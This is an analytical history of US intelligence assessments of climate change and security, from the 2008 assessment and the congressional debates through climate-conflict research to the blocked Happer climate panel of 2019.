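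The analysts expected climate change to cause harm abroad through water scarcity, poor harvests and damage to infrastructure. Scarce water and poor harvests would push people to move within their countries or across borders, which could cause friction between the migrants and the people they joined. Damage to infrastructure would cost money and add to political strain. The analysts thought these effects would worsen existing troubles such as poverty, weak institutions and bad leadership, and that conflict was more likely within states than between them. Burrows told the committees that fights over water were not inevitable, since the risk falls where countries have institutions for settling such disputes.

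The best-known judgment is that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030. It was a sensible corrective to talk of climate wars, but the word "alone" makes it almost impossible to refute, because states rarely fail for a single reason. "Unlikely" also allows a chance of up to 45 per cent on the probability scale the agencies now use. Officials would have learned more from an estimate of how much climate change raised the risk of failure in the weakest states.

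The analysts were more specific about the armed forces. More droughts, floods and storms would mean more humanitarian emergencies, and other countries would turn to the United States for help. Relief work uses the same transport aircraft, ships and support units that the military needs for war, so the analysts warned of strained readiness and less "strategic depth for combat operations". They did not say how many relief operations they expected or how large a force these would need. When a member asked for figures, Burrows said the analysts had judged only that such emergencies were more likely and would probably draw the United States in.

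The most contested judgment in the statement was that efforts by governments, businesses and the public to cut emissions and adapt to climate change "may affect US national security interests even more than the physical impacts". Edward Markey, who chaired the House's committee on global warming and had read the classified text, said this idea did not appear there and asked how the analysts could have reached it without studying the policies. Fingar answered that it was the agencies' own judgment and that the important word was "may". Nobody yet knew, for example, whether wider use of nuclear power would help more countries build bombs, or how measures taken in India might harm Pakistan. The idea is plausible because climate policy consists of deliberate acts by states, but the agencies had no analysis to support it as a finding. Fingar more or less conceded this when he gave it as a reason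 for further study.

### Sub-Saharan Africa, step by step

The analysts judged that sub-Saharan Africa would remain the region most vulnerable to climate change. Enough of the material is public for readers to see how they could have reached that judgment.

They began with the science. Temperatures had risen across Africa since the 1960s, and since about 1970 rainfall had become more erratic, with more intense and widespread droughts. Studies pointed to possibly severe farm losses in the Sahel, West Africa and southern Africa. The most dramatic figure in the statement is a possible fall of up to 50 per cent in the yields of some rain-fed crops by 2020. It is easy to misread this upper limit as a forecast for African farming in general.

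Among countries that already had multiple signs of instability, Levy and colleagues found some of the largest increases in water scarcity in Mozambique, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Somalia. South Africa, Sudan and Côte d'Ivoire were among the worst on the general vulnerability index. Côte d'Ivoire is on both lists, so an analyst would naturally look there first. However, the water ranking comes from the model run in which both climate and population change, so part of the increase would have occurred without climate change.

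The next step was to judge how well each country could cope, which could change its place on the list. In Marien's summary of the chapter on Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, Senegal faces the most widespread and harmful climate problems of the three but is best able to deal with them. Desert was spreading in northern Nigeria and erosion was a problem elsewhere in the country, and the worst case was that climate change would contribute to the failure of the state. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had a violent recent history, but the projected changes there were modest, and the contributors thought climate would add only "a few drops of fuel". These are the views of outside scholars, published three years later, and the classified matrix may differ from them.

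The analysts then applied the security test. Drought in Nigeria does not directly affect the American homeland, so most of the region could meet the test only through indirect effects, most clearly the American resources needed to respond. In the statement, Fingar warned that without food aid the region would probably become less stable, with violent ethnic clashes over land in particular. He also expected "extensive and novel operational requirements" for Africa Command, the new American military headquarters for the continent. Food aid and troops both use American resources, so the region met the test.

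Every step in this sequence is reasonable, but an important link between drought and violence is missing. In his written statement, Fingar called climate-induced tensions "a main contributor to instability in several areas of Africa", as if this were already true in 2008, but in his oral summary the same day he used the future tense. The climate projections could not establish this claim, and Levy and colleagues had assumed it when they built their tables. The country specialists may have believed it, but the public record doesn't show what evidence they used. When Markey asked about Darfur, Fingar was more careful and said that drought was only one cause of the crisis, alongside religious, ethnic and economic ones.

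### Low to moderate confidence

At the last working-level meeting on the text, agency representatives gave the assessment a confidence level of low to moderate. Fingar told the committees that the reason was a "cascade of uncertainties". The climate projections, the effects of climate change on each country and the experts' opinions about who could cope were uncertain, and the judgment about American security rested on all three. For illustration, if a conclusion depended on four successive steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, it would hold only about 41 per cent of the time.

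Fingar's second reason for the modest confidence was that the agencies had a lot of information but could not judge its quality for themselves. An analyst who doubts an agent can check the agent's record, but the Council's analysts had no similar way to test a climate model, so their modest confidence partly reflected their own lack of expertise. The assessment also had a single confidence label. Mike Thompson, a member of the intelligence committee, pointed out that parts of such a document can deserve more confidence than others, but the public could not tell which. Mowatt-Larssen told the committees, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, that the agencies might have underestimated the threat as easily as overestimated it, so low confidence does not mean that the danger was exaggerated.

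In the statement, Fingar listed what would have improved the assessment. The analysts wanted regional and local climate models, especially for rivers and extreme weather, because global projections were not detailed enough to assess individual states. They wanted better data on how climate affects farming, economies and politics within countries, but much of that data did not exist. They also needed to know which populations and infrastructure lay in the path of future storms. Universities and other parts of the government could do most of this research openly, and the Council did not want to duplicate it.

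The hardest gap to fill was in understanding how people behave. Fingar said that a better explanation of "past and current human behavior" would greatly improve the analysis, and he hoped for models that combined social, economic, political and military factors. Until such models existed, he said, judging how a society would develop would remain an imprecise exercise in scenarios. This was a fair description of the assessment's weakest point. With better rainfall projections, the analysts would have known more about Nigeria's harvests, but they would still have had to guess how Nigerians would respond to a bad one.

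The Council planned three further studies. One would look at selected countries and regions in depth, and another at how climate change might alter relations between the major powers. The third would examine the security effects of using carbon capture, biofuels, renewable energy and nuclear power to reduce emissions. ODNI's list for the regional work includes India, China, Russia, North Africa, Mexico and the Caribbean, and Southeast Asia with the Pacific islands, but not sub-Saharan Africa.

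## Congress, secrecy and the CIA climate centre, 2007 to 2016

The agencies classified the 2008 assessment, although the House of Representatives had voted a year earlier for a climate estimate that the public could read. Section 407 of the intelligence authorisation bill for 2008 (Congressional Record, 2007) gave the Director of National Intelligence 270 days to send Congress an estimate of the geopolitical effects of climate change and what they meant for American security. The estimate had to look 30 years ahead and cover countries that mattered strategically to the United States and faced serious effects, as well as countries where mass suffering might spill across borders. The Director had to consult scientists and assess how well these countries could respond. The whole estimate, including the key judgments, had to be unclassified, though the Director could add a classified annex.

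### The vote of May 2007

Peter Hoekstra of Michigan, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, moved to delete the section. In a debate that ran past midnight on 10 May, he asked what the agencies could add to a subject on which the government already planned to spend about $7 billion the next year. "What secrets are we going to steal?" he said. Mike Rogers, another Michigan Republican, listed departments that already had climate programmes. He said that an analyst or case officer takes five to seven years to train, and that he wanted those people looking for Osama bin Laden. Several Republicans called the work "bugs and bunnies", a phrase they took from the former CIA director George Tenet. The phrase referred to the 1990s, when the agencies lost money and staff while also helping the MEDEA scientists.

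Hoekstra and Darrell Issa of California also complained that the section named no scientific starting point. Issa said Republicans had asked in committee to give the agencies the UN's findings on warming, or any other group's. The request was sensible, and the Council did much the same a year later when it took the IPCC's projections as given.

Other attacks on the bill were careless. Hoekstra said the agencies would have 180 days, but the text gave them 270. Rogers said the bill required them to monitor the environment with spy satellites, but section 407 contained no such requirement. Issa predicted that the work would be hugely expensive, divert satellites and lead to American deaths, but the Council ended up working from open sources.

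Silvestre Reyes of Texas, the Democratic chairman of the intelligence committee, replied that the data existed and that the administration was already drafting a joint assessment. Senior intelligence officials had assured his staff that the work would not take resources from anything more urgent. Anna Eshoo said the section asked only for a study of climate change's effects on security, not of climate change itself. At least one Republican, Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, agreed with them. He described himself as a conservative and had joined Edward Markey in asking for the requirement.

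Markey's main example came from General Gordon Sullivan, the Army's chief of staff when American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993. In Sullivan's account, drought in Somalia caused famine, famine brought food aid, warlords fought over the aid, and the United States intervened and lost 19 men. This is a good reason to ask how drought can draw in American troops, but a weak basis for predicting that it will, because Somalia's government had collapsed before the troops arrived. In a country with a working government, drought might have led to food aid without an intervention.

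Supporters of the estimate also had trouble describing a danger without an enemy. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Reyes told the House Rules Committee that climate was an area where the country might be vulnerable to terrorists. David Dreier, a California Republican, asked whether he meant that a terrorist could affect the global climate. "We don't know," Reyes answered. On the House floor, Eshoo said the agencies were already studying how America's enemies could use climate change against it. Section 407 mentions no enemies, and its supporters would have made a better case by keeping to its text.

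The House rejected Hoekstra's amendment on 11 May by 229 votes to 185, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 336* (2007), and then passed the bill by 225 to 197. The climate requirement is missing from Voteview's summary of the bill's later text, which never became law. The Senate approved the final version by 51 to 45, according to wtfvote.us' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008*, but President Bush vetoed it in March 2008, mainly because it limited how the CIA could interrogate prisoners. By then the Council was well into its own assessment, which no law required it to publish.

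### A distraction, or work that nobody else did

Republicans repeated the same objections when Fingar presented the assessment to two House committees in June 2008. James Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin said it was his third hearing on climate and security in that Congress, and that he saw little new because so much of the material came from the IPCC. He thought voters cared more about the price of petrol. Issa, according to the House transcript, called such projects "a dangerous diversion of intelligence resources" at a time when the agencies were short of analysts to track terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

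Yet Issa also said it was reasonable to ask the CIA and the State Department what would happen if a drought or famine occurred. He objected to intelligence officers judging whether it would occur, which he considered a matter for climatologists. The Council had divided the work in almost the same way. His remaining argument was about priorities. National Review published a message from an unnamed contact in Congress who called the hearing "a new low" for the Democrats and complained that the agencies had contracted out most of the analysis. But contracting out weakened the argument about priorities, because intelligence analysts did not have to do the studies that universities carried out.

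The more serious objection is that the intelligence agencies should leave such subjects to scientific bodies. Rogers's list in 2007 included NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation, which certainly knew more about the climate than the CIA did. But neither they nor the IPCC judge whether a foreign government can cope with a failed harvest, or what it might do to its neighbours. The State and Defense Departments were also on the list, but the people there who make such judgments mostly belong to the intelligence community. Assessing how states would behave therefore required people outside the science agencies.

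Assessing climate change did not necessarily require spies, and the Council used none in 2008. It relied so heavily on outside scholars that a good university could have done most of the work, apart from the last step of weighing American interests. Even there, the agencies' main advantage was that security officials were used to reading their reports. Hoekstra's question about secrets therefore deserved a better answer than it got in 2007. Some secrets were worth stealing, such as a government's private plans for a shared river, but the Council did not look for them.

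Democrats also made more of the assessment than it could support. Markey called it "a clarion call to action" and wanted to use it to build support for cutting emissions, a subject the Council had deliberately avoided. In the dispute over Fingar's sentence on the risks of climate policy, Markey suggested that the administration had politicised the intelligence. Fingar replied that the White House had played no part in the assessment. Its budget office had reviewed the public statement, as it normally does, and asked for no changes to that passage. Because the assessment was secret, the public could not check Markey's charge against it.

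### Why a document built on open sources stayed secret

*Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment* (Weisshaar, 2008) reports that the two parties agreed on almost nothing except that the assessment should be declassified. Democrats wanted federal agencies and businesses to use it to prepare. Republicans thought the analysts had added nothing that needed to be secret, because they had worked only from open sources. "Information is information; knowledge is knowledge," said Fingar, who did not accept that open material was worth less than secret intelligence.

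The agencies had marked the document "confidential", the lowest level of classification and one that Eshoo said they rarely used. American rules allow officials to classify a collection of public facts if combining them reveals something new that could damage national security. Here the new information was the list of countries that the agencies thought least able to cope. According to Santarsiero (2025) in *Hidden cost*, Fingar's position was that a country on the list might use it to press the United States and other rich countries for more aid.

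Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had also recently made it policy that the key judgments of intelligence estimates should not be declassified, partly because analysts who expected publication might write less boldly, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* reported. The agencies nevertheless published the key judgments of the Iran estimate in December 2007. The policy does little to explain the secrecy of the climate document, because Fingar had already made its main conclusions public.

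Fingar's worry about aid is easier to defend than it may look. Columbia University's researchers had openly ranked countries by vulnerability, but an academic ranking does not commit any government. If the US government had officially found that a friendly state could not look after its own people, that state's ministers could have quoted the finding in every negotiation, and they would probably have taken offence. The Center for Climate & Security's *Chronology of Military and Intelligence Concerns About Climate Change* lists the commissioned regional papers that the Council published in 2009. They carried a notice that they did not reflect official American positions, so the Council seems to have made the same distinction.

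But the diplomatic convenience of avoiding requests for money is a poor reason to keep a warning from the people it concerns. Some members of Congress argued at the time that vulnerable countries should have the information so that they could prepare. The Council could have removed the names and released the rest, or put the names in a classified annex, as section 407 would have allowed.

Santarsiero runs a climate transparency project at the National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for the release of government records. She adds that the argument is no longer persuasive. The 2021 estimate publicly names 11 countries as especially vulnerable, so the agencies have already done what Fingar wanted to avoid. But Santarsiero overstates how useful the older document would be. Small island states would learn little from it about how fast the sea will rise, because it took its projections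 from a public 2007 report. It would be more useful to historians and analysts, who could compare the agencies' judgments about particular governments with what happened to them.

On 28 February 2025 the National Security Archive called on the Director of National Intelligence to release the 2008 assessment. *Archive Calls on DNI to Declassify 2008 Report on Security Implications* includes the remark "There's no secret stuff in here" in its headline material. Former senior intelligence officials had told the Archive that the assessment was "far superior" to the 2021 estimate, but nobody without a security clearance can check that claim. The assessment was still classified in March 2025, almost 17 years after the agencies finished it.

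### The CIA's climate centre

In September 2009 the CIA, then under Leon Panetta, opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security. According to Gizmodo, the center would assess what climate change meant for American security, without doing climate science of its own, and help decide which satellite images and other data the agencies could release to scientists. The work on data release continued that of MEDEA.

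Republicans in Congress objected at once, on much the same grounds as in 2007. That autumn, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming proposed barring the CIA from spending money on the centre, but the Senate rejected the proposal. He and his allies thought the agency should be hunting terrorists instead. The centre's supporters could not answer them by showing what it produced, because the CIA kept all of it secret.

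Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence who worked with the National Security Archive, asked under the Freedom of Information Act for any of the centre's studies or reports on the effects of global warming. In September 2011 the CIA replied that it had found relevant material and that all of it was classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2011), which monitors government secrecy, accepted that some of the centre's work might deserve protection, such as work that drew on secret sources, but did not believe that every passage had to be withheld. It concluded that the blanket refusal gave people a better reason to doubt the centre's value than the Republicans had offered.

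The refusal is hard to defend, because the Act requires agencies to release the parts of a document that can reasonably be separated from the secret parts. The CIA also funded public work on the same subject. It commissioned *Climate and Social Stress*, which the National Research Council published in 2012, and helped fund a Harvard study of climate extremes that appeared the same year. Given its support for this public work, the CIA could presumably have released a few pages of its own.

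The secrecy also meant that outside experts could hardly correct the centre's analysis, because they were not allowed to read it. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that much of the expertise on climate change lies in universities, companies and private organisations. It warned that "compartmentalizing climate change impact research can only hinder progress" and proposed that the Director of National Intelligence set up a new group to study how climate change would affect politics and economies abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Intelligence Org on Climate Change is Needed, DSB Says*, this group would work with outsiders and share most of its findings inside and outside the government.

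The Board did not criticise the CIA centre openly, but its proposal for an open group suggests it thought the centre was not doing the job. An open group could not publish what an agent had learned about a foreign cabinet's plans for a drought, or share it with outside scholars who lacked clearances. The Board allowed for this by asking for openness "for the most part". Public analysis would come first, with a smaller secret supplement where the sources required it, much as the House had proposed in 2007.

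The CIA closed the centre in 2012, after about three years, and moved its work to an office that dealt with economics and energy. Neither the centre's critics nor its defenders had evidence to show whether it had wasted money or been useful.

### The memoranda of September 2016

The National Intelligence Council was more open in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. On 21 September 2016 it published the memorandum *Implications for US National Security of Anticipated Climate Change* in full. The Council expected climate change to cause wide-ranging security problems over the next 20 years and described six ways this could happen: less stable countries, greater social and political tensions, scarcer and more expensive food, worse health, weaker investment and economic competitiveness, and abrupt changes in the climate and other surprises.

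The Council expected most of the risk over the following five years to come from individual extreme weather events and worsening strains such as water shortages. Over 20 years, it expected slower changes, such as rising seas, to add to these. This gave officials a better sense of timing than the 2008 statement, which used a single horizon of 2030. But the memorandum was much less ambitious than the 2008 assessment. It had no comparable country-by-country exercise behind it, and its list of six paths to trouble is so broad that it is difficult to prove wrong.

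On the same day Obama signed a presidential memorandum that addressed the old question of who should do this work by having scientists and intelligence agencies do it together. It set up a joint working group of some 20 federal agencies, led by officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office. The group was meant to get climate data to the people who assessed foreign countries, and to let those people tell the scientists what they needed. It had 90 days to write an action plan, which made the plan due on 20 December, a month before Obama left office.

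## From climate to conflict: what research could and could not tell the analysts

The 2016 working group was meant to supply better climate data, but better data could solve only part of the analysts' problem. In both the 2008 assessment and the 2021 estimate, they had to reason from physical change to political violence, and researchers disagreed about how often physical change leads to violence.

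### Four stages and three links

The argument linking climate to conflict has four stages. Climate stress, a slow change in temperature or rainfall, makes events such as severe drought more likely. A drought that ruins harvests can cause social stress, such as hunger, migration or anger at the government. Social stress can lead to a security outcome such as a rebellion. An analyst can be wrong about each of the three links between these stages, and the errors compound.

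Some invented figures for a single warming country show how quickly this happens.

| Link | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A severe drought strikes within ten years | 50% | 40–60% |
| The drought causes hardship that the government cannot manage | 30% | 20–40% |
| The hardship leads to armed conflict | 20% | 5–40% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 3 per cent chance of armed conflict by this route. Using the lowest figure at every link gives 0.4 per cent, and using the highest gives 9.6 per cent, which is 24 times as much. The true chance probably isn't at either extreme, since that would require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction, but even half that range would be awkward for an official deciding whether to act.

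If climatologists could establish that the chance of drought was exactly 50 per cent, the range would shrink only a little, to between 0.5 and 8 per cent. If researchers instead knew that exactly one such crisis in five ended in armed conflict, it would shrink to between 1.6 and 4.8 per cent. In this example, the research on human behaviour that Fingar had asked for in 2008 would narrow the range much more than knowing the exact chance of drought.

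The 3 per cent also includes risk that would have existed without climate change. If the country would have faced a 40 per cent chance of drought without warming, its risk of conflict by this route would have been 2.4 per cent, and warming has added 0.6 of a percentage point. People who call a war a climate war usually don't subtract this baseline risk.

### The study the agencies commissioned

In 2010 the intelligence agencies asked for a review of what scientists knew about these links. The National Research Council's review, *Climate and Social Stress* (2013), first appeared in 2012. Its 14-member committee included Fingar and Marc Levy, whose team at Columbia University had ranked countries for the 2008 assessment. The committee looked about ten years ahead and only at countries other than the United States.

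The committee paid most attention to the steps between a climate event and conflict. How much harm a drought or flood does depends on how many people are in its path, how vulnerable they are, and how well they and their government cope afterwards. The committee found that political upheaval after a disaster usually comes less from the disaster itself than from a government's failure to help, or from a widespread belief that it failed. Analysts can often judge these weaknesses better than they can predict the weather.

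Pakistan was one of the committee's examples. Between 2010 and 2012, low flows in the Indus River contributed to blackouts and shortages of irrigation water. People rioted, mainly over the blackouts. But by 2010 Pakistan had less than a third as much water per person as in the 1950s, and its fast-growing population needed ever more irrigation. The foreign minister blamed India for taking water upstream, while the head of the river authority blamed climate change. Ordinary variation in the weather may have been enough to cause the crisis, because the country had no water to spare.

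Similarly, the committee cited a projection that the number of people exposed to coastal flooding in India would rise from about 5 million to 28 million over 60 years. Social and economic change accounted for about 13 million of the increase, and climate change and sinking land together accounted for about 10 million. In Côte d'Ivoire, which ranked high in the Columbia tables, almost all of the projected increase came from social and economic change.

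The committee found contradictory studies on the last link, from hardship to violence. One found that new civil conflicts were twice as likely in the tropics in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, as in the cooler La Niña years. Another, which matched African rainfall to the places where civil wars began between 1960 and 2004, found no direct short-term relationship between drought and the start of civil war. In northern Kenya, contrary to the assumption that scarcity breeds violence, researchers found that herders killed one another more often in wet seasons, and settled their differences and shared water in dry ones.

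The committee concluded that the links between climate events and security were "complex, contingent, and not understood nearly well enough to allow for prediction". Yet it also thought it prudent to expect that, within a decade, some climate events would overwhelm the countries they struck and require an international response. The two conclusions are compatible because one can expect such events to happen somewhere without being able to predict where.

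The committee gave low priority to forecasting, because small errors at each step could change which dangers policymakers heard about. It advised the agencies instead to monitor climate events, who is exposed to them, how easily those people are harmed, how well they cope, and whether a failure to cope could become an American security problem. It also recommended regular stress tests, in which analysts assume that a plausible but severe event has struck a particular country, then work out who would suffer, what the government would do and how people would react if it did too little. The committee thought 12 to 15 countries would need such tests over the next decade, or 50 to 60 if the United States also counted its wider foreign policy and humanitarian concerns. The 2008 assessment had covered about 60.

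This was good advice, because a stress test doesn't require anyone to know the probability of the drought, and it concentrates the work on a few countries that specialists know well. It still depends on judgment about how people will react, and analysts could check that judgment only by later comparing their tests with real disasters. The committee asked for this kind of review. It also wanted researchers to study disasters that had no political consequences, since cases that all ended in violence cannot show how often violence follows.

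### The dispute over an average

*A Climate of Conflicts?* (Buhaug and Rudolfsen, 2015) put the risk of civil conflict in dry and tropical climates at seven to ten times the risk in continental ones, but found little evidence that variation or change in the climate explains the difference. Hot countries are also poorer on average, and many have weak governments, so comparing Chad with Canada reveals almost nothing about the effect of heat.

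Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, dealt with this by relying on studies that compare a place with itself. They collected 60 studies covering 45 sets of data on conflict, and where a study did not meet their standard they reanalysed its data. Their basic model was:

conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is the place and t is the period. The term μ accounts for whatever makes one place permanently more violent than another, such as its colonial history, and θ accounts for whatever affects every place in the same period, such as a world recession. The error, ε, is whatever is left over. The number of interest, β, measures how much conflict in a place changes when the weather is unusual for that place.

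The 2013 paper "Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict" found that when the climate moved one standard deviation (a measure of its normal year-to-year variation) towards more heat or more extreme rainfall, violence between individuals rose by 4 per cent and conflict between groups by 14 per cent. These are median estimates of relative increases, so a country with a 5 per cent yearly risk of civil conflict would move to 5.7 per cent. The effect was important, according to the paper, because inhabited regions were expected to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Multiplying 14 per cent by four gives a rise of up to 56 per cent in conflict between groups, but this assumes that people respond to lasting warmth as they have responded to a hot year, which may not be true of farmers who have decades to change their crops.

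In *One effect to rule them all?* (2014), Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 colleagues objected to how the 2013 analysis calculated its average. Most of the studies of modern conflict between groups covered African countries, often in the same years, so they were not independent and the result looked more precise than it was. The studies also measured very different things, from bloodless land seizures to civil war. Where researchers had tested several measures of climate, the 2013 analysis used only one, often the one with the strongest effect.

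When Buhaug and colleagues kept only civil conflicts, included all the main climate measures and looked at conflict one period after the weather, the median effect fell to 3.5 per cent, with uncertainty wide enough to include large effects in either direction. They thought an average over such different studies had little meaning, so they did not offer 3.5 per cent as the true figure. They also did not argue that climate has no influence on war.

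In *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) replied that the critics had misclassified studies and made statistical and coding errors, and that correcting these restored the original result. Their updated review, *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel 2014), estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature increases conflict between groups by 11.3 per cent.

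The critics are more convincing about what the average means. Buhaug and colleagues point out that the 2013 paper's own supplement includes a calculation that lets the effect differ between studies, which gives a range from a fall of 7.8 per cent to a rise of 40.1 per cent. But Hsiang and his co-authors had good reasons for comparing each place with itself over time, and 21 of their 30 studies of conflict between groups found an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. An intelligence analyst could reasonably have concluded that unusual heat sometimes makes fighting more likely, though neither side's average would have helped much in assessing Nigeria.

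### Eleven experts and their estimates

Some of the same researchers later tried to work out what they agreed on. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues recruited 11 experts with differing views and disciplines from a list of about 65 scholars. According to New Security Beat, they included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, among the most vocal opponents in the earlier dispute. Interviewers questioned each expert for six to eight hours, pressing them to explain how they might be wrong. The experts then met for two days, after which they could revise their estimates.

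The experts assessed organised armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, and every expert's range included 10 per cent. They all thought other causes mattered much more. From a list of 16, they ranked four as especially influential: poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting. They ranked climate low and considered its influence the most uncertain of all.

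The experts also estimated how often climate substantially raises the risk of conflict. Their average answer was 5 per cent for conflicts so far, 13 per cent for a world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and 26 per cent for one about 4°C warmer. At 4°C, individual answers ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. These are not forecasts, because the experts had to assume that societies would stay as they are. A country that becomes richer and better governed might face less risk despite the warming.

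These numbers are informed opinions, and a different 11 experts might have given others. They are still useful because people who had spent years attacking one another's methods gave overlapping estimates. A more serious problem, which Hulme raised in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, is that the study blurs climate with climate change. The 3 to 20 per cent covers every influence of the weather over a century, including droughts that would have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions. The share due to human-caused warming must be smaller, and the experts did not estimate it separately.

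The experts had low confidence in the mechanisms linking climate to conflict, and this was the most important finding for the intelligence agencies. A failed harvest may make it easier to recruit rebels, because young men have less to lose by leaving the farm. But it may also leave people too busy finding food to fight, or leave an armed group unable to feed itself. Mach and colleagues describe effects in both directions, and an analyst would need to know which applied in a given country before issuing a warning.

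### Drought and the Syrian war

The Syrian civil war became the best-known example of the chain from climate change to conflict. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) argued that human influence on the climate had made a three-year drought as severe as the one from 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely. The drought ruined crops and sent large numbers of farming families to the cities. Kelley and colleagues wrote that, in a country with poor government and wasteful farming policies, it had "a catalytic effect" on the unrest that began in 2011. President Obama and his secretary of state, John Kerry, linked the drought to the war.

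Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, tested the argument one link at a time, beginning with rainfall. The drought was severe in the north-east, where in 2007–08 Qamishli received 25 per cent of its normal rain and Deir ez-Zor 12 per cent. But the years immediately before and after were merely dry, and by 2009–10 rainfall was back to about normal or better. In the same period Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had more rain than usual.

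Whether greenhouse gases contributed is harder to settle. Kelley and colleagues had found a drying trend since 1931, but their figures covered a region that included Syria and parts of 14 other countries. Selby and colleagues pointed out that only a fifth of the region's rainfall records showed a significant decline. They also doubted that a linear trend suits rainfall in dry regions, which varies widely from decade to decade, and concluded that there was no clear evidence of a human contribution. In a comment on their article, Hendrix (2017) disagreed on this point and found the case for a climate signal in the drought convincing.

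The critics had a stronger case on the next two links. Selby and colleagues concluded that the drought had caused far less migration than often claimed, and that there was no solid evidence that the migrants helped start the war. Hendrix agreed that Kelley and colleagues had done very little to show that the drought led to the conflict.

Dara'a, the southern town where the first large protests of 2011 broke out, had received close to its average rainfall. An analyst relying on a perfect drought map in 2010 would have been watching the other end of the country. The drought could still have mattered if migrants brought their grievances south, but evidence for that link is missing.

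Part of the trouble is that people meant different things when they said that climate "contributed" to the war. Selby and colleagues separate four claims: that drought was the final spark, the main cause, a significant cause, or a cause of unknown weight. They found that Kelley and colleagues moved between several of these claims in a single paper. Nobody can disprove the fourth claim, but it gives a policymaker nothing to act on.

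Selby and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who assert a link, which is right for a historical claim about why a war began. Warnings need a different standard, as the National Research Council's committee recognised, because governments often have to prepare for dangers that nobody can prove in advance. An analyst's warning in 2009 that the drought might add to unrest in Syria would have been reasonable even if historians later decided that the drought had made no difference.

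### How much confidence the evidence deserved

Low to moderate confidence was about right for the 2008 assessment as a whole, and later research supports that caution, but individual judgments deserved different confidence levels. Moderate confidence suited the judgments that the effects would be mostly indirect and would fall hardest on poor, badly governed countries, because the analysts had fairly good grounds for them. Any judgment that depended on the last link, from hardship to violence, deserved low confidence. Eleven years later, specialists who studied that link still had low confidence in how it worked.

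Fingar's statement that climate-induced tensions were "a main contributor to instability in several areas of Africa" went beyond the evidence. He was making a claim about causes already at work, which requires the historian's standard of proof, and the research then available did not meet that standard. According to the National Research Council, the first large collection of studies on climate and conflict, in a 2007 issue of the journal *Political Geography*, had found no systematic connection between the two. Even Darfur, the example people cited most often at the time, was doubtful. Selby and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found the war there neither began during a drought nor directly followed one.

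The sentence may have been true of some places, since "several areas" could mean a few districts where herders and farmers fought over land. But "a main contributor" is a strong claim for a factor that the 2019 panel ranked well below poverty, weak states and past wars. The evidence available in 2008 could support the assessment's milder judgment that climate change would worsen existing problems, with low confidence in any link to violence.

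## The blocked testimony of 2019 and the new advisory council, 2017 to 2020

The intelligence agencies kept warning about climate change after Donald Trump became president in 2017. Their annual threat assessments for 2017, 2018 and 2019 all had pages on it, as the Center for Climate and Security's *Climate and Security Resources* shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House blocked intelligence aide's written testimony on climate change* reports that Trump rejected the view that climate change threatened national security.

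Officials who dislike such a warning can change the security judgment, for example by making analysts write that drought will not weaken a particular government, or they can change the scientific baseline that supports it. Analysts will find the second kind of interference harder to resist, because they usually know more about foreign governments than White House staff do but, as Fingar admitted in 2008, cannot check the climate science themselves. In 2019 White House officials tried to change the baseline twice, first by planning a new committee and then by editing an analyst's testimony to Congress.

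### William Happer's panel

William Happer, a retired Princeton physicist, spent a year on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on security and foreign policy. He had no training in climate science and had founded a group that says the world needs more carbon dioxide. *How a climate critic landed in the White House* (Waldman, 2019) reports that Happer lost an earlier government job in 1993, after telling Vice President Gore's staff that greenhouse gases did not threaten humanity.

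In February 2019 reporters obtained a draft order for a Presidential Committee on Climate Security, which Happer was organising. According to the Associated Press' *Climate change doubter is leading effort to advise Trump* (2019), the NSC would fund and oversee the 12-member committee. The committee would check the government's climate reports "for scientific accuracy" and advise on what climate change meant for security. Eos reported that its advice would reach the president through Happer.

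A second opinion can be valuable when intelligence agencies rely on outside science. In 1974 the CIA would have gained a lot from asking other climatologists about Reid Bryson's forecasts. But the organiser of this review had already made up his mind. Francesco Femia, who ran a think tank on security risks, told the Associated Press that he would welcome a serious White House study by climate scientists and security experts, but that this was not one.

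Within days the NSC seemed to have dropped the formal committee. The Center for Climate and Security (2019) said NSC staff now planned to have an internal group of scientists conduct an "adversarial" review with less publicity. On 5 March, 58 former military and national security leaders wrote to Trump to oppose the idea.

Opposition inside the White House probably mattered more. Trump's science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, and his chief economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, opposed the plan, while his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, supported it. Waldman's *Death of climate panel prompted Happer resignation* (2019) reports that officials shelved it because they feared an open attack on climate research would hurt Trump in the 2020 election. Trump seems to have liked the plan. One of Happer's associates said the president had asked at a meeting about the progress of the committee he had approved. But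 Trump never issued the order, and Happer left in September 2019.

Myron Ebell, who had led Trump's transition team at the Environmental Protection Agency, said the larger aim was to reopen the finding on which federal climate policy rests, once the panel had discredited the National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on climate change in the United States. If Ebell was right, the panel had less to do with national security than its name suggested.

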